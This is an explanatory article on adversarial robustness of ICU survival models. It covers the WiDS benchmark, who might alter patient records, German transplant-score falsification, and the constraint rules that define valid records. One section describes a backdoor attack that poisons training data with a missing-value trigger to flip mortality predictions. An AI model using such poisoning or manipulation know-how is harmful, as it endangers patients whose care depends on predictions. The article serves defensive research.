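# Adversarial robustness of ICU survival models and the ethics of using them for triage

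## ICU survival models and what an adversarial test asks of them

An ICU survival model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. It uses recorded data to estimate whether a patient in an intensive care unit (ICU) will die in hospital. Its input is the patient's record, one row of a table with values such as age, diagnosis, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. Its output is a risk of death between 0 and 1 and, usually, a predicted class, death or survival. Hospitals have used simpler tools of this kind for about forty years, mostly to compare groups of patients. Some computer scientists now also propose using such models for triage, which means deciding whom to treat first, or whom to treat at all when there are not enough resources for everyone.

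Once a prediction can affect an individual patient's care, it matters how easily small changes to the patient's record can alter it. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that small changes to its input don't change its predictions, even changes chosen to do the most damage. Most research on this property concerns images and text. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended it to tables, testing more than 200 models on data about botnets, loans, malware, phishing and intensive care. The ICU data come from a 2020 contest known as WiDS.

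### From severity scores to learned models

ICU survival models developed from severity scores that doctors could calculate on paper. The best known is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which MIT News dates to the early 1980s. Its second version gives points for how far twelve measurements strayed from normal at their worst in the first 24 hours, then adds points for age and chronic illness. A formula fitted to past patients converts the total into a probability of death. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) is simpler. It gives zero to four points for each of six organ systems, for a total between 0 and 24. Its designers wanted to describe organ failure, and it was used to forecast death only after it became clear that patients with higher totals died more often.

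*Predicting Mortality of ICU Patients* (Mark, 2012) gives fair comparison as the main motive for developing such scores. Patients at one hospital may die more often than patients at another, or patients on one drug more often than patients on another, simply because they were sicker to begin with.

Learned models replace the hand-made points with weights that an algorithm fits to thousands of past records. *DeepSOFA*, from 2019, describes a neural network that builds on SOFA and draws on 36,216 ICU stays at one Florida health system. Brima and Atemkeng (2025), in *Robustness and Scalability Of Machine Learning for Imbalanced Clinical Data*, compared model types on emergency and ICU data. They found that XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, held its performance most steadily as the rarer outcomes became rarer, while neural networks degraded more sharply. Simonetto and colleagues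 ran their adversarial tests only on neural networks. They report that these perform on a par with XGBoost in ordinary use, but a hospital might well choose XGBoost, and the adversarial results may not apply to it.

Most of these models reach a prediction in two steps. They first compute a single number *z*, which is higher the more the record resembles those of patients who died. The sigmoid function then turns *z* into a risk *p* between 0 and 1:

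*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A threshold converts the estimated risk into a predicted class, which is death if the risk is at or above the threshold and survival if it is below. Many programs use 0.5 by default, but other values are possible. Liang, Jiang and Zhang (2023), in *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates of Patients*, set their threshold at 0.0833, the death rate in their sample. A patient with an estimated risk of 0.2 is a predicted survivor at a threshold of 0.5 and a predicted death at 0.0833.

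### Counting right and wrong predictions

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 ICU patients will survive, and 90 of them die (these numbers are invented). A confusion matrix sorts the patients by predicted and actual outcome.

| | Predicted to die | Predicted to survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| Survived | 87 | 823 | 910 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of deaths that the model predicted, is 70% (63 of 90). Precision, the share of predicted deaths that occurred, is 42% (63 of 150). Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, is 88.6%, which is lower than the 91% that predicting survival for every patient would score.

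Raising recall usually lowers precision. If a lower threshold makes the model flag 300 patients, it might correctly flag 80 of the 90 who die. Recall would then rise to 89%, and precision would fall to 27%.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of survivors wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5. With 90 deaths and 910 survivors there are 81,900 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.88 means that the model ranks 72,072 of them correctly, counting each tie as half.

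Because AUC depends only on the order of the risks, a model could double every risk below 0.5 and keep much the same AUC. Calibration is a separate property that measures how well the predicted risks match observed death rates. A model can do well on both. In *GOSSIS-1-eICU*, Raffa, Johnson and colleagues (2022) report an AUC of 0.904 for a modern severity score on 39,318 American test patients, with 0.992 observed deaths for every death predicted.

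### The WiDS 2020 dataset

In early 2020, the Stanford-based programme Women in Data Science ran a contest to predict hospital death using data from the first 24 hours of intensive care (Lee, Raffa and colleagues, 2020, *WiDS (Women in Data Science) Datathon 2020*). It drew 951 teams from more than 80 countries, and the organisers ranked them by AUC. The data came from GOSSIS (Global Open Source Severity of Illness Score), an MIT initiative to build a severity score that works across countries.

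The contest organisers released 91,713 ICU stays with outcomes and, for scoring, another 39,308 without them. Adversarial testing requires known outcomes, so the benchmark uses only the stays that have them. Ren, Zhao and Zhang (2022), in *Mortality prediction in ICU Using a Stacked Ensemble Model*, count 83,798 survivors (91.4%) and 7,915 deaths (8.6%) in that group.

The patients in the WiDS table were probably treated mostly or entirely in American hospitals. Lee and colleagues describe the data as part of an international effort that includes over 200 American hospitals and partners in Brazil, Argentina, Sri Lanka, New Zealand and Australia, but that describes the consortium as a whole. The table's two parts add up to 131,021 stays. The US portion of the GOSSIS data, which Raffa and colleagues published separately, has 131,051 patients from 204 hospitals, all discharged in 2014–15. Liang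 and colleagues also treat WiDS as a sample of US hospitals. The similar totals are only circumstantial evidence, but if WiDS does come from the US portion of GOSSIS, a model trained on it has learned from American intensive care of more than ten years ago.

Each record in the benchmark version has 186 features, or input values, including age, vital signs, laboratory tests, blood gases and 40 items connected with APACHE. For vital signs and laboratory tests, a record typically gives the lowest and highest values in the first hour and in the first 24 hours, so it shows how far a patient's blood pressure fell but not when or for how long. Two of the features are APACHE's own predicted probabilities of death. A model trained on WiDS can therefore use an older model's predictions, and this seems to help. Ren and colleagues raised their AUC from 0.862 to 0.879 by incorporating the APACHE results.

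The table is also missing many values. Only about 300 of the 91,713 records are complete, and 95 features are missing for at least a fifth of patients. Anyone who trains a model on WiDS has to drop those features or fill in the gaps with estimates, so some of the model's inputs are guesses even before an attack.

PhysioNet, which hosts the WiDS data, restricts access to users who sign a data use agreement. Simonetto and colleagues give the licence as the PhysioNet Restricted Health Data License 1.5.0. Under the PhysioNet agreement of the same name and version, users may not try to identify patients or hospitals, or share their access with anyone else.

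### Three uses, and which are in practice

The established use of ICU survival models is adjusting hospital statistics. A hospital adds up its patients' predicted risks and compares the total with the number of deaths that occurred. Liang and colleagues did something similar with WiDS, using 47,852 patients in 124 hospitals. Raw death rates ranged from 0.88% to 28.30%. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the range under their preferred model was 4.82% to 12.06%. Much of the apparent gap between hospitals came from differences in their patients, or from chance in hospitals with very few patients (one had three).

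Tohyama, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality Prediction Performance Under Geographical, Temporal, and COVID-19 Pandemic Dataset Shift*, describe risk models as widely used for evaluating quality of care, managing resources and grouping patients in research. *The case for an international severity of illness scoring system*, also from 2025, concedes that an international score would probably do worse within any one country than scores already calibrated there. A wrong prediction in this setting slightly distorts a hospital's average but doesn't change the patient's treatment.

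A model that warns of deterioration runs during the patient's stay, and a rising risk prompts someone to look at the patient. Many hospitals already use simple early-warning scores on general wards. It is harder to tell how learned models are used in intensive care, because much of the published work tests them only on historical data. Gallardo Gómez, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Toward transparent clinical decision support in the ICU*, predicted death within 72 hours for 106,449 patients, of whom 4.8% died. They present the model as a step towards decision support, but it did not influence any patient's care. Older scores are also being automated. Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, developed an algorithm that calculates SOFA in the ICU and examined how its results relate to death within 30 days.

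Rationing scarce beds is triage in the strict sense, and there is little evidence for learned models in this role. Tohyama and colleagues' "resource management" is a broad term and does not establish that any hospital uses such a model to refuse someone a bed. Rationing by score appears mainly in emergency plans, some of which have used SOFA. The link between the WiDS contest and triage comes from Simonetto and colleagues, who mention triage in passing as a possible use of the prediction. Lee and colleagues do not give triage as a purpose of the contest.

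The data are poorly suited to deciding whom to admit, because many of the features summarise a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and are not available when a doctor makes that decision. A model that relies on these features could at most inform a later decision, such as whether a patient should keep a bed that another patient needs.

### A small change that flips the prediction

A perturbation is any change to a record, whether deliberate, accidental or random. An adversarial example is a record with a small perturbation, found by searching for one that makes the model predict the wrong class.

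In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia later dies. The model gives her *z* = 0.12, a risk of 0.53, which is above its threshold of 0.5, so it correctly predicts her death. Each extra beat per minute in her highest heart rate adds 0.02 to *z*, each extra point of lowest systolic blood pressure subtracts 0.03, and each extra unit of lactate (a blood chemical that rises when tissues lack oxygen) adds 0.4. Someone looks for small changes to these measurements that lower the predicted risk.

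| Measurement | Original | Changed | Effect on *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest heart rate (beats per minute) | 118 | 115 | −0.06 |
| Lowest systolic pressure (mmHg) | 88 | 91 | −0.09 |
| Highest lactate (mmol/L) | 4.1 | 3.9 | −0.08 |

Together the changes lower *z* to −0.11 and the risk to 0.47. The model now predicts survival, although the woman is as ill as before.

The search chooses changes that all push the predicted risk in the same direction. Changes of the same size with random signs partly cancel out. If her heart rate had gone down by three, her blood pressure down by three and her lactate up by 0.2, the predicted risk would have risen to 0.56 and the class would have stayed the same. A model can therefore handle random error well and still fail when changes are chosen to alter its prediction.

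This patient's prediction was easy to change because her risk was already close to the threshold. In this simple model, the same three changes would move a patient with a risk of 0.90 only to 0.88. Neural networks don't guarantee such a small effect, because the influence of one heartbeat per minute or one unit of lactate can differ between patients and may be very large for some records. Researchers can't read these effects from a short list of weights, so they have to search record by record, within a maximum distance from the original called the perturbation budget (ε). The altered record must also remain possible, because a lowest heart rate above the highest one would reveal the tampering.

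Simonetto and colleagues attack only the patients who died and whom the model had correctly predicted to die. If the search fails, the prediction still counts as correct. In the example of 1,000 patients, that leaves 63 records to attack, since the model had already missed the other 27 deaths. If the search flips 21 of the 63, 42 correct predictions remain and recall falls from 70% to 47%. For WiDS, they call this recall under attack "robust accuracy".

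The test therefore covers only one kind of failure, in which an altered record makes a dying patient look like a likely survivor. This is the more dangerous error if staff attend first to the patients at highest risk. If they instead reserve beds for those most likely to live, the more dangerous error is a false prediction of death, because a likely survivor could be denied a bed. The benchmark never attacks the 823 records where that could happen.

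## Who or what could change a patient's record

An adversarial test needs a threat model, which states who or what might change a record, why, which fields they could change and which prediction they would want. Without one, a drop in recall from 70% to 47% is hard to interpret, because the search may have changed fields that nobody could change in practice or pushed the prediction in a direction that nobody wants.

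There seems to be no recorded attack on an ICU survival model in clinical use. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) reported that cutting-edge attacks had not yet appeared anywhere in health care. That was seven years ago, and a hospital that never compares its model's inputs with the original measurements might not notice an attack. Testing is still worthwhile because people do change medical records on purpose when money or scarce treatment depends on them, and because searching for the most damaging change also finds fragile predictions, whether or not anyone would ever exploit them.

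| Source of change | Motive | Access | Fields within reach | Direction wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff seeking priority for a patient | Treatment for that patient | They write the record and order the tests | Reported treatments, diagnoses, choice and timing of measurements | Higher risk if the sickest come first, lower risk if likely survivors do |
| Billing | Payment | Doctors and coders choose the codes | Diagnoses, chronic illnesses, severity grades | Usually sicker, so higher risk |
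| Outside tampering | Money or sabotage | A records system, or messages between systems | Possibly any field | Either |
| Poisoned training data | Control over later predictions | The training data, then the patient's record | Recorded outcomes and a planted pattern | Either |
| Honest error | None | Any person or device that records data | Any field | None, though some errors lean one way |

### Which wrong prediction does harm

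In a warning system, a false prediction of death leads staff to make an unnecessary check, and a long run of them may teach staff to ignore the alarm. A false prediction of survival deprives the patient of attention. If a hospital instead rations beds by chance of survival, a false prediction of survival can give a patient a bed that someone else needed.

A doctor trying to get her patient a bed would want the predicted risk of death to be low if the hospital favored patients likely to survive, and high if it treated the sickest first.

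Hospital comparisons give hospitals a reason to record patients as sicker than they are, because a higher total predicted risk makes the same number of deaths look better. Exaggeration can raise that total without moving any patient across the classification threshold, and a test that only counts changed classifications would then miss it.

The WiDS benchmark searches only for changes to a patient's record that push the model's prediction towards survival. Someone could make such changes to sabotage a warning system, or a doctor could make them to game a rule that favours likely survivors. The benchmark doesn't cover changes that make a patient look sicker, which are the best-documented kind of manipulation.

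### Money as a motive

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues build their case on American medical billing. Insurers want to pay less, and they increasingly use machine learning to screen claims. Hospitals want insurers to pay more, and doctors have long shaped their records to influence decisions on claims. Some of this is fraud, such as upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the patient received.

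Some coding choices are harder to judge. The Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. Every code on such a claim is true, and the patient may well benefit, but the doctor has still chosen the codes to get a particular decision from the insurer.

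The article predicts that such behaviour will become more technical as insurers ask for more evidence. If an insurer wants a photograph of a mole before it pays for removal, a fraudster might first send a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer then checks whose mole it is, the fraudster might make an invisible change to a photograph of the right patient's mole.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that altered inputs can defeat medical image classifiers. They attacked three, for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, which were normally 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% accurate. When they had full knowledge of the model, they cut accuracy to zero on all three. When they instead prepared the attack on a separately trained model of the same design, accuracy on the original fell to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%,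 so an attacker may not need access to the hospital's own model. However, the images had far more input values than the 186 in a WiDS record.

Billing data give some evidence about fields closer to those in an ICU table. Sun, Dutton and Jena (2018), in *Comparison of Anesthesia Times and Billing Patterns by Anesthesia Practitioners*, examined 4,221 American practitioners and found that 212, about 5%, reported suspiciously many cases with round-number durations. Coustasse, Frame and Mukherjee (2018), in *Is Upcoding Anesthesia Time the Tip of the Iceberg in Insurance Fraud?*, report that the share of patients whose physical condition anaesthetists graded as higher-risk rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 13.2% in 2013, and attribute this mainly to better payment. Sicker patients or more careful grading could explain part of the rise. But if staff choose diagnoses or severity grades with payment in mind,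 a survival model that uses those fields will overestimate risk, even though nobody was trying to influence the model.

In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson, the policy paper's lead author, answers "Nowhere close!" when asked whether adversarial attacks are the biggest concern in medical machine learning. He worries more about models that meet a new patient population, learn accidental patterns or discriminate. He also thinks people are unlikely to use adversarial attacks to hurt patients, and notes that pacemaker hacks had been possible for over a decade but few people seemed motivated to carry them out. In his view, one should check whether the people who supply the data want something different from the people who run the algorithm. In many settings they may not. ICU staff who both enter the data and receive the warnings have little reason to fool a warning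 system. They would have a much stronger reason if the same model decided who got a bed.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to the idea of an "attack". Staff who work with automated systems often adjust an input because the system has got a case wrong, which he calls a workaround. In the laboratory, a workaround is the opposite of an attack because it corrects a mistake instead of causing one. In practice, nobody may know the right answer for an individual case, and the two can look identical. Slee also complains that the *Science* article treats doctors as the likely attackers and mostly neglects insurers. This is partly fair, although the 2018 preprint includes a hypothetical insurer that alters eye images to avoid paying for surgery.

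A hospital eventually learns whether an ICU patient died, so an adversarial test of a survival model has an outcome to check against. The doctor doesn't know the outcome when she enters the data. One death also doesn't show that a predicted risk of 30% was wrong, since about 30 of every 100 such patients are expected to die. A doctor who changes a record because she thinks the model has underrated her patient may be correcting the record or corrupting it, and the test can't show which.

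### Priority scores in German transplant medicine

The closest documented parallel to gaming an ICU model comes from liver transplantation. The MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) uses three blood values (bilirubin, creatinine and a measure of clotting) to estimate a patient's risk of dying within three months. Germany adopted it in 2006 to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics*. A higher score puts a patient nearer the front of the list. In 2012 it emerged that several centres had made patients' cases look more urgent than they were.

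The case that set off the scandal involved a transplant surgeon in Göttingen. In six of the cases before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, he had arranged for false reports of dialysis to go to Eurotransplant, the organisation that allocates donated organs in Germany and seven other countries (BGH, 2017). Dialysis lowers creatinine, so the scoring rules assign the maximum creatinine value, 4.0 mg/dl, to any patient who has had dialysis twice in the week before the blood test.

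The surgeon reported a treatment that never took place, which could raise a patient's MELD score substantially without any change to the measured creatinine. The standard MELD formula includes the term 9.57 × ln(creatinine), so replacing a creatinine of 1.0 with 4.0 adds 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13 points. A score of 6 corresponds to a 1% risk of death within three months, and a score of 40 to a 98% risk.

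The trial court found that all his patients urgently needed a transplant and that he wanted to improve their chances. It found no sign that he had taken improper payments and did not find that ambition was his main motive. He knew that another patient might lose a liver and die as a result. But he trusted that the first patient he had pushed down the list would get another offer in time, because patients with very high scores usually had more than enough offers.

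The Göttingen court acquitted him in 2015, and the Federal Court upheld the acquittal in 2017. The Federal Court saw no legal error in the finding that, in the cases involving false dialysis reports, prosecutors had not proved intent to kill or injure. It left open whether breaking the allocation rules could ever amount to homicide or bodily harm. In two other cases, he had put patients on the waiting list before they had completed six months without alcohol, and the court held that breaking that rule could not justify punishment.

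The scandal also changed how Germany checks transplant centres. Before 2012, auditors looked only at individual cases that had aroused suspicion. They then began to visit every centre every three years and compare the data sent to Eurotransplant with the original patient files. *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Verrel, 2020) reports the results for 2,153 transplants in 61 liver, heart and lung programmes from 2010 to 2012, most of them performed before centres had any reason to expect such a check. Auditors found what they judged to be systematic violations in 14 programmes (23%) and in almost 19% of cases. They counted transposed digits and similar slips separately.

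The false data varied by organ. Liver centres misreported tumours and dialysis. Heart centres misreported the dose and duration of drugs that qualified a patient for high-urgency status. Lung centres misreported oxygen needs, or ran tests under conditions that made the results look worse. Auditors also found signs that someone had altered the original files at some heart and lung centres. One heart centre had given a qualifying drug only at intervals that exactly matched the deadlines for renewing high-urgency status. It did not disclose the intermittent dosing, which it defended as modern treatment.

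The 19% figure needs careful interpretation because many of the violations at liver centres concerned the disputed alcohol rule and involved no false measurement. Some limits for hearts and lungs appeared only in Eurotransplant's manual and not in the guidelines, and the audit teams did not always judge similar cases alike. Verrel had taken part in many of the audits. Even so, the findings establish that staff at more than one hospital falsified clinical data to raise patients' priority. Germany has since made it a specific criminal offence to falsify patient data that affect organ allocation.

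An ICU survival model would create the same pressure to falsify records only if something as valuable as an organ depended on its output. If beds did depend on it, a test should include the kind of change seen in Germany, often a large false statement in one or two fields that staff report themselves. The usual adversarial search makes small changes to many fields and could easily miss this.

### Tampering from outside

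An intruder would need access to the records system, or to the messages that carry results from laboratories and monitors to the model. In 2018, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues thought American hospitals were poorly protected. Five companies supplied about half the market for electronic records and hundreds of others supplied the rest, and these companies had no universally shared way to authenticate a sender or check that a message had arrived unaltered. Hospitals were also slow to replace old systems, and as late as 2013 most still coded diseases with a scheme from 1978. Some of this may have improved since.

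Weak protection makes tampering possible, but an attacker also needs a reason to do it. An intruder who can rewrite a patient's results could also cause harm in cruder ways, such as deleting them. Small, carefully chosen changes are useful mainly to someone who wants a particular prediction without anyone noticing the tampering.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest that, as a defence, a hospital could compute a hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint of the data, at the moment of measurement and store it safely. If the data that reach the model produce a different hash, something changed on the way. Slee fears that such checks would also block workarounds and reduce doctors to supervised data-entry technicians. That danger seems smaller if the hospital checks only readings from machines and leaves doctors free to correct their own entries. But a hash can reveal only changes made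 after capture, so it would not have exposed the German dialysis reports, which were false when someone entered them.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere before the model is trained. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered records to the training data so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever a record contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other records.

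In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) carried out a backdoor attack on four types of model that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used MIMIC-III, a research database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Each stay becomes a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements, or 816 cells, of which 57% are empty on average. Software fills the gaps with earlier or typical values and produces a mask, a second grid that marks which cells hold real measurements. The mask helps the model because the choice of what to measure carries information about the patient.

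The trigger was a pattern of gaps in the mask. The researchers added it to a small share of the training records and reversed the outcomes recorded in them. At test time, they added the same pattern to new patients' records. To make the trigger hard to notice, they used a neural network that had learned ordinary patterns of missing data.

In the simplest model, the trigger produced the chosen answer 98% of the time with only 0.4% of the training data poisoned, which would be about 370 records in a table the size of WiDS. An earlier method, which altered the measurements themselves, needed 3%.

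The researchers measured the attack's wider damage with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Random guessing would have scored 0.115 on their test data. Poisoning 2% of the training data lowered the models' scores by as much as 0.45 and left every model below random guessing. The attack worked in both directions, which the researchers call "false alarm" and "missing detection".

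Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the backdoor. On patients without the trigger, the average score fell by only about 0.01. The calibration curves of the clean and poisoned models never differed by more than 0.04. An adversarial search that changes measurements but not the gaps would be unlikely to find the backdoor either.

The attacker needs access twice, first to the training data and later to the patient's record. Joe and colleagues imagine someone who distributes a poisoned public dataset or runs a cloud service that trains models. A hospital that trains on its own records, or downloads data directly from a trusted host, would be harder to attack. The attack is also likely to be weaker against models that don't take the mask as input. Joe and colleagues base their claim that people would not notice the trigger on a calculation of how closely the patterns resembled real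 ones. They did not ask clinicians or auditors to look for it.

### Honest error and the value of a worst case

Most wrong values in a record are probably accidental. Someone transposes two digits, a sensor slips, or a nurse enters a reading in the wrong row. Such errors don't always cancel out across patients. The German court noted that laboratories differ in the blood values they report for MELD, and that the score disadvantages patients with little muscle even when nobody has made a mistake.

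Research on medical models treats accidents and attacks as separate problems. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, reviewed 274 studies and found eight meanings of robustness. The most common was resistance to input changes that usually arise by accident. Studies of deliberate attacks dealt only with deep learning, and about 90% of that work used images. Balendran and colleagues explain that an attack on an image is meant to be invisible to a person, and that this idea suits tables less well.

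An adversarial search can be useful even where nobody has a motive to attack. It shows how a model performs in the worst case, and whether the model has failed to learn which differences between inputs shouldn't matter. Finlayson's FAQ describes this as perhaps the most important reason for the research. If a trivial difference in lactate changes a patient's predicted class, doctors should know that before they rely on the model, whatever might cause the difference.

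The worst case is a poor guide to how often an accident would change a prediction. If a simple model has 186 features with the same weight *w*, and each feature changes by the same small amount *δ*, an attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move *z* by 186*wδ*. If the directions are random and independent, *z* typically moves by only √186 × *wδ*, or about 13.6*wδ*. The attacker's change is nearly 14 times as large, and random changes will almost never match it. A hospital that wants to know how often honest errors change predictions has to test realistic errors.

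An adversarial search is more informative about accidental errors when it finds nothing. If no change within the perturbation budget can alter a prediction, no accidental error of that size can either. But this holds only if the search has ruled out every possible change. Most searches try a limited number, so a failed attack may have missed one that would have worked.

The test setup should depend on the model's intended use and the likely source of changes to the record. If staff might change a record to get a patient priority, the test should allow large changes to the few fields they report themselves, and search for changes that move the predicted risk in whichever direction would help the patient. If the concern is honest error, the test should vary each measurement by about as much as it varies in practice, and look for false predictions of both death and survival.

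## Writing down which patient records are possible

A search for misleading records needs rules about which records could exist. Otherwise it may find that the model fails on an impossible record, such as one with a lowest heart rate of 130 and a highest of 90, and that failure would not show how the model performs on real patients. Each rule is called a constraint, and a record is valid if it satisfies all the stated constraints.

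*Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024), a thesis that grew out of work with a Luxembourg bank, describes two sources of constraints. Some come from what the data describe, such as the rule that a bank transaction has a positive amount. Others come from how engineers summarise the data, such as the rule that a customer's smallest transaction can't be larger than their average one. An ICU table needs both kinds. The first rules out a negative heart rate, and the second rules out a daily minimum heart rate above the daily maximum.

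### Four types of constraint

In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) devised a general language for constraints and tested it on finance and cybersecurity data. The later work on WiDS uses the same language. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which introduced the attack used to produce the WiDS results, sorts the constraints into four types.

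| Type | What it fixes | Example from intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | Which fields the attacker cannot change | Age stays as it is |
| Boundaries | The lowest and highest accepted value of a field | Oxygen saturation lies between 0% and 100% |
| Data type | Whether a field holds a whole number, a continuous number or a category | A patient can't be halfway between two admission types |
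| Feature relationship | How the values of several fields fit together | Lowest heart rate is not above highest heart rate |

According to *Datasets*, the software guide for the TabularBench benchmark, the first three types go into a spreadsheet that lists each feature's data type, its minimum and maximum, and whether an attacker can change it. Relations go into a separate code file, where a line such as "feature 1 ≤ feature 0" is enough.

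Simonetto and colleagues set the boundaries for their loan data at the most extreme values in the training set. With the same method, a single typing error in an ICU table could widen the permitted range for every patient. Limits from a physiology textbook avoid that problem but may exclude a rare patient who really did have a sodium of 175.

The immutability flags should follow from the threat model, since a doctor and an intruder in the records system can change different fields. An attacker who can rewrite a patient's age will succeed much more easily than one who can change only a few measurements. In the benchmark's loan data, 19 features are immutable because the lender controls them, and in its botnet data 324 of 756 are immutable. The description of WiDS doesn't give this number, so anyone who relies on the WiDS results should look up the flags in the software.

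### The grammar, and how a rule becomes a number

The language has a two-line grammar:

```
ω := ω1 ∧ ω2  |  ω1 ∨ ω2  |  ψ1 ⪰ ψ2  |  f ∈ {ψ1, ..., ψk}
ψ := c  |  f  |  ψ1 ⊕ ψ2  |  xi
```

Here ω is a constraint, ψ is a numerical expression, and the vertical bars separate the permitted forms. A constraint can be two constraints joined by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), a comparison between two expressions, or a requirement that a feature *f* take one of several listed values. The symbol ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. An expression can be a constant *c*, a feature, or two expressions joined by one of the four arithmetic operations.

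The last form, *xi*, is the value that feature *i* had in the original record, so it allows rules about how a feature can change. The rule *f* = *xi* means the feature can't change, and *f* ≥ *xi* means it can't decrease. The second rule would describe a billing clerk who can add diagnoses to a record but can't delete existing ones.

If-then rules also fit the grammar, because "if A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B". For example, if a patient came from elective surgery, the record must also mark the patient as post-operative.

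A yes-or-no check doesn't show which way a search should move, so Simonetto and colleagues turn each constraint into a penalty. The penalty is zero when the record satisfies the constraint and grows as the record moves further from satisfying it.

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ψ1 ≤ ψ2 | max(0, ψ1 − ψ2) |
| ψ1 < ψ2 | max(0, ψ1 − ψ2 + τ), where τ is a tiny number |
| ψ1 = ψ2 | The difference between ψ1 and ψ2, without its sign |
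| *f* is one of several values | The distance from *f* to the nearest of them |
| A and B | The penalty for A plus the penalty for B |
| A or B | The smaller of the two penalties |

For the patient with a lowest heart rate of 130 and a highest of 90, the penalty is max(0, 130 − 90) = 40. If the search reduces the lowest heart rate to 95, the penalty falls to 5, and at 90 it reaches zero. A constraint with an "or" takes the smaller of its two penalties because the record needs to satisfy only one side. A record is valid only when the penalties for all the constraints add up to zero.

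A program has to use the original units when it checks relations between values, such as whether a patient's lowest heart rate is below or equal to the highest. Neural networks usually work with rescaled inputs, and the 2021 framework assumes that each runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the lowest heart rate in a table ranges from 0 to 175 and the highest from 60 to 220. A patient whose heart rate stayed at 120 all day would have a rescaled lowest value of 0.69 and a rescaled highest value of 0.38, so a program that compared the rescaled values would reject a possible record.

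### The 30 or 31 relations for WiDS

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* counts 30 relations for WiDS. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues give 31 in the main text and 30 in the appendix. This difference is unlikely to change the results much. It matters more that all the relations are linear, meaning that each only compares a weighted sum of features with a limit.

A related paper, *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024), builds such constraints into programs that generate artificial records. WiDS is one of its six datasets, and its example constraint is that the highest haemoglobin must be at least as high as the lowest. PiShield's *Tabular data generation*, a guide to software for the same purpose, lists 31 linear inequalities for WiDS and repeats the haemoglobin example. That version of the data has 109 features and is used to predict diabetes,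 so its constraints may differ from those in the mortality benchmark, even though there are 31 in both.

A list of 30 is short for this table. Many measurements appear four times, and because the first hour is part of the day, the four values have a fixed order:

lowest in the day ≤ lowest in the first hour ≤ highest in the first hour ≤ highest in the day

That takes three inequalities per measurement. Ten measurements would use up the benchmark's whole list, and WiDS has more than ten. If the benchmark keeps all 186 features, its list must leave out some of these rules, unless single entries combine several of them. An attack could then lower a day's highest heart rate below the first hour's highest and still count as valid.

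According to TabularBench, all the records in its supplied datasets satisfy their constraints. This checks that the rules aren't too strict for the patients in the table, but not that they are strict enough, since an empty list of rules would also pass. The benchmark counts an invalid record as a failed attack, so a missing rule can make a model look weaker than it is, and an overly strict rule can make it look stronger.

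Filled-in values also need checking, because they can make a record impossible before anyone attacks it. If a patient's lowest measured lactate is 4.1 and software fills in the missing highest value with the table's typical 2.0, the lowest value exceeds the highest.

### Formulas that connect fields

Some fields are calculated from others. Body mass index (BMI), for example, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. This formula involves division and a square, so it can't be on a list of linear relations. The constraint language could express it easily, since the benchmark's loan data already includes a considerably more complicated formula that relates a monthly instalment to the loan's amount, interest rate and term.

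Mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, is roughly one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic pressure. This formula is linear, but it applies at a single moment. WiDS stores extremes over an hour or a day, and the lowest systolic pressure may have come at 3 a.m. and the lowest diastolic pressure at noon. A weaker rule still holds. At every moment, both pressures are at least as high as their lowest values that day, so the mean pressure can never have been lower than the formula gives for those two values:

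lowest mean pressure ≥ (lowest systolic pressure + 2 × lowest diastolic pressure) / 3

The same reasoning sets an upper limit on the highest mean pressure. Because the one-third formula is approximate, the constraint needs a tolerance of a few mmHg, or it will reject real patients' records.

The anion gap, which helps doctors find the cause of acidic blood, is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate. With values of 140, 104 and 24, it is 12. If a table holds all four values from the same blood sample, anyone who changes one must also change another to keep the record consistent. If the table holds only daily extremes, only an inequality holds.

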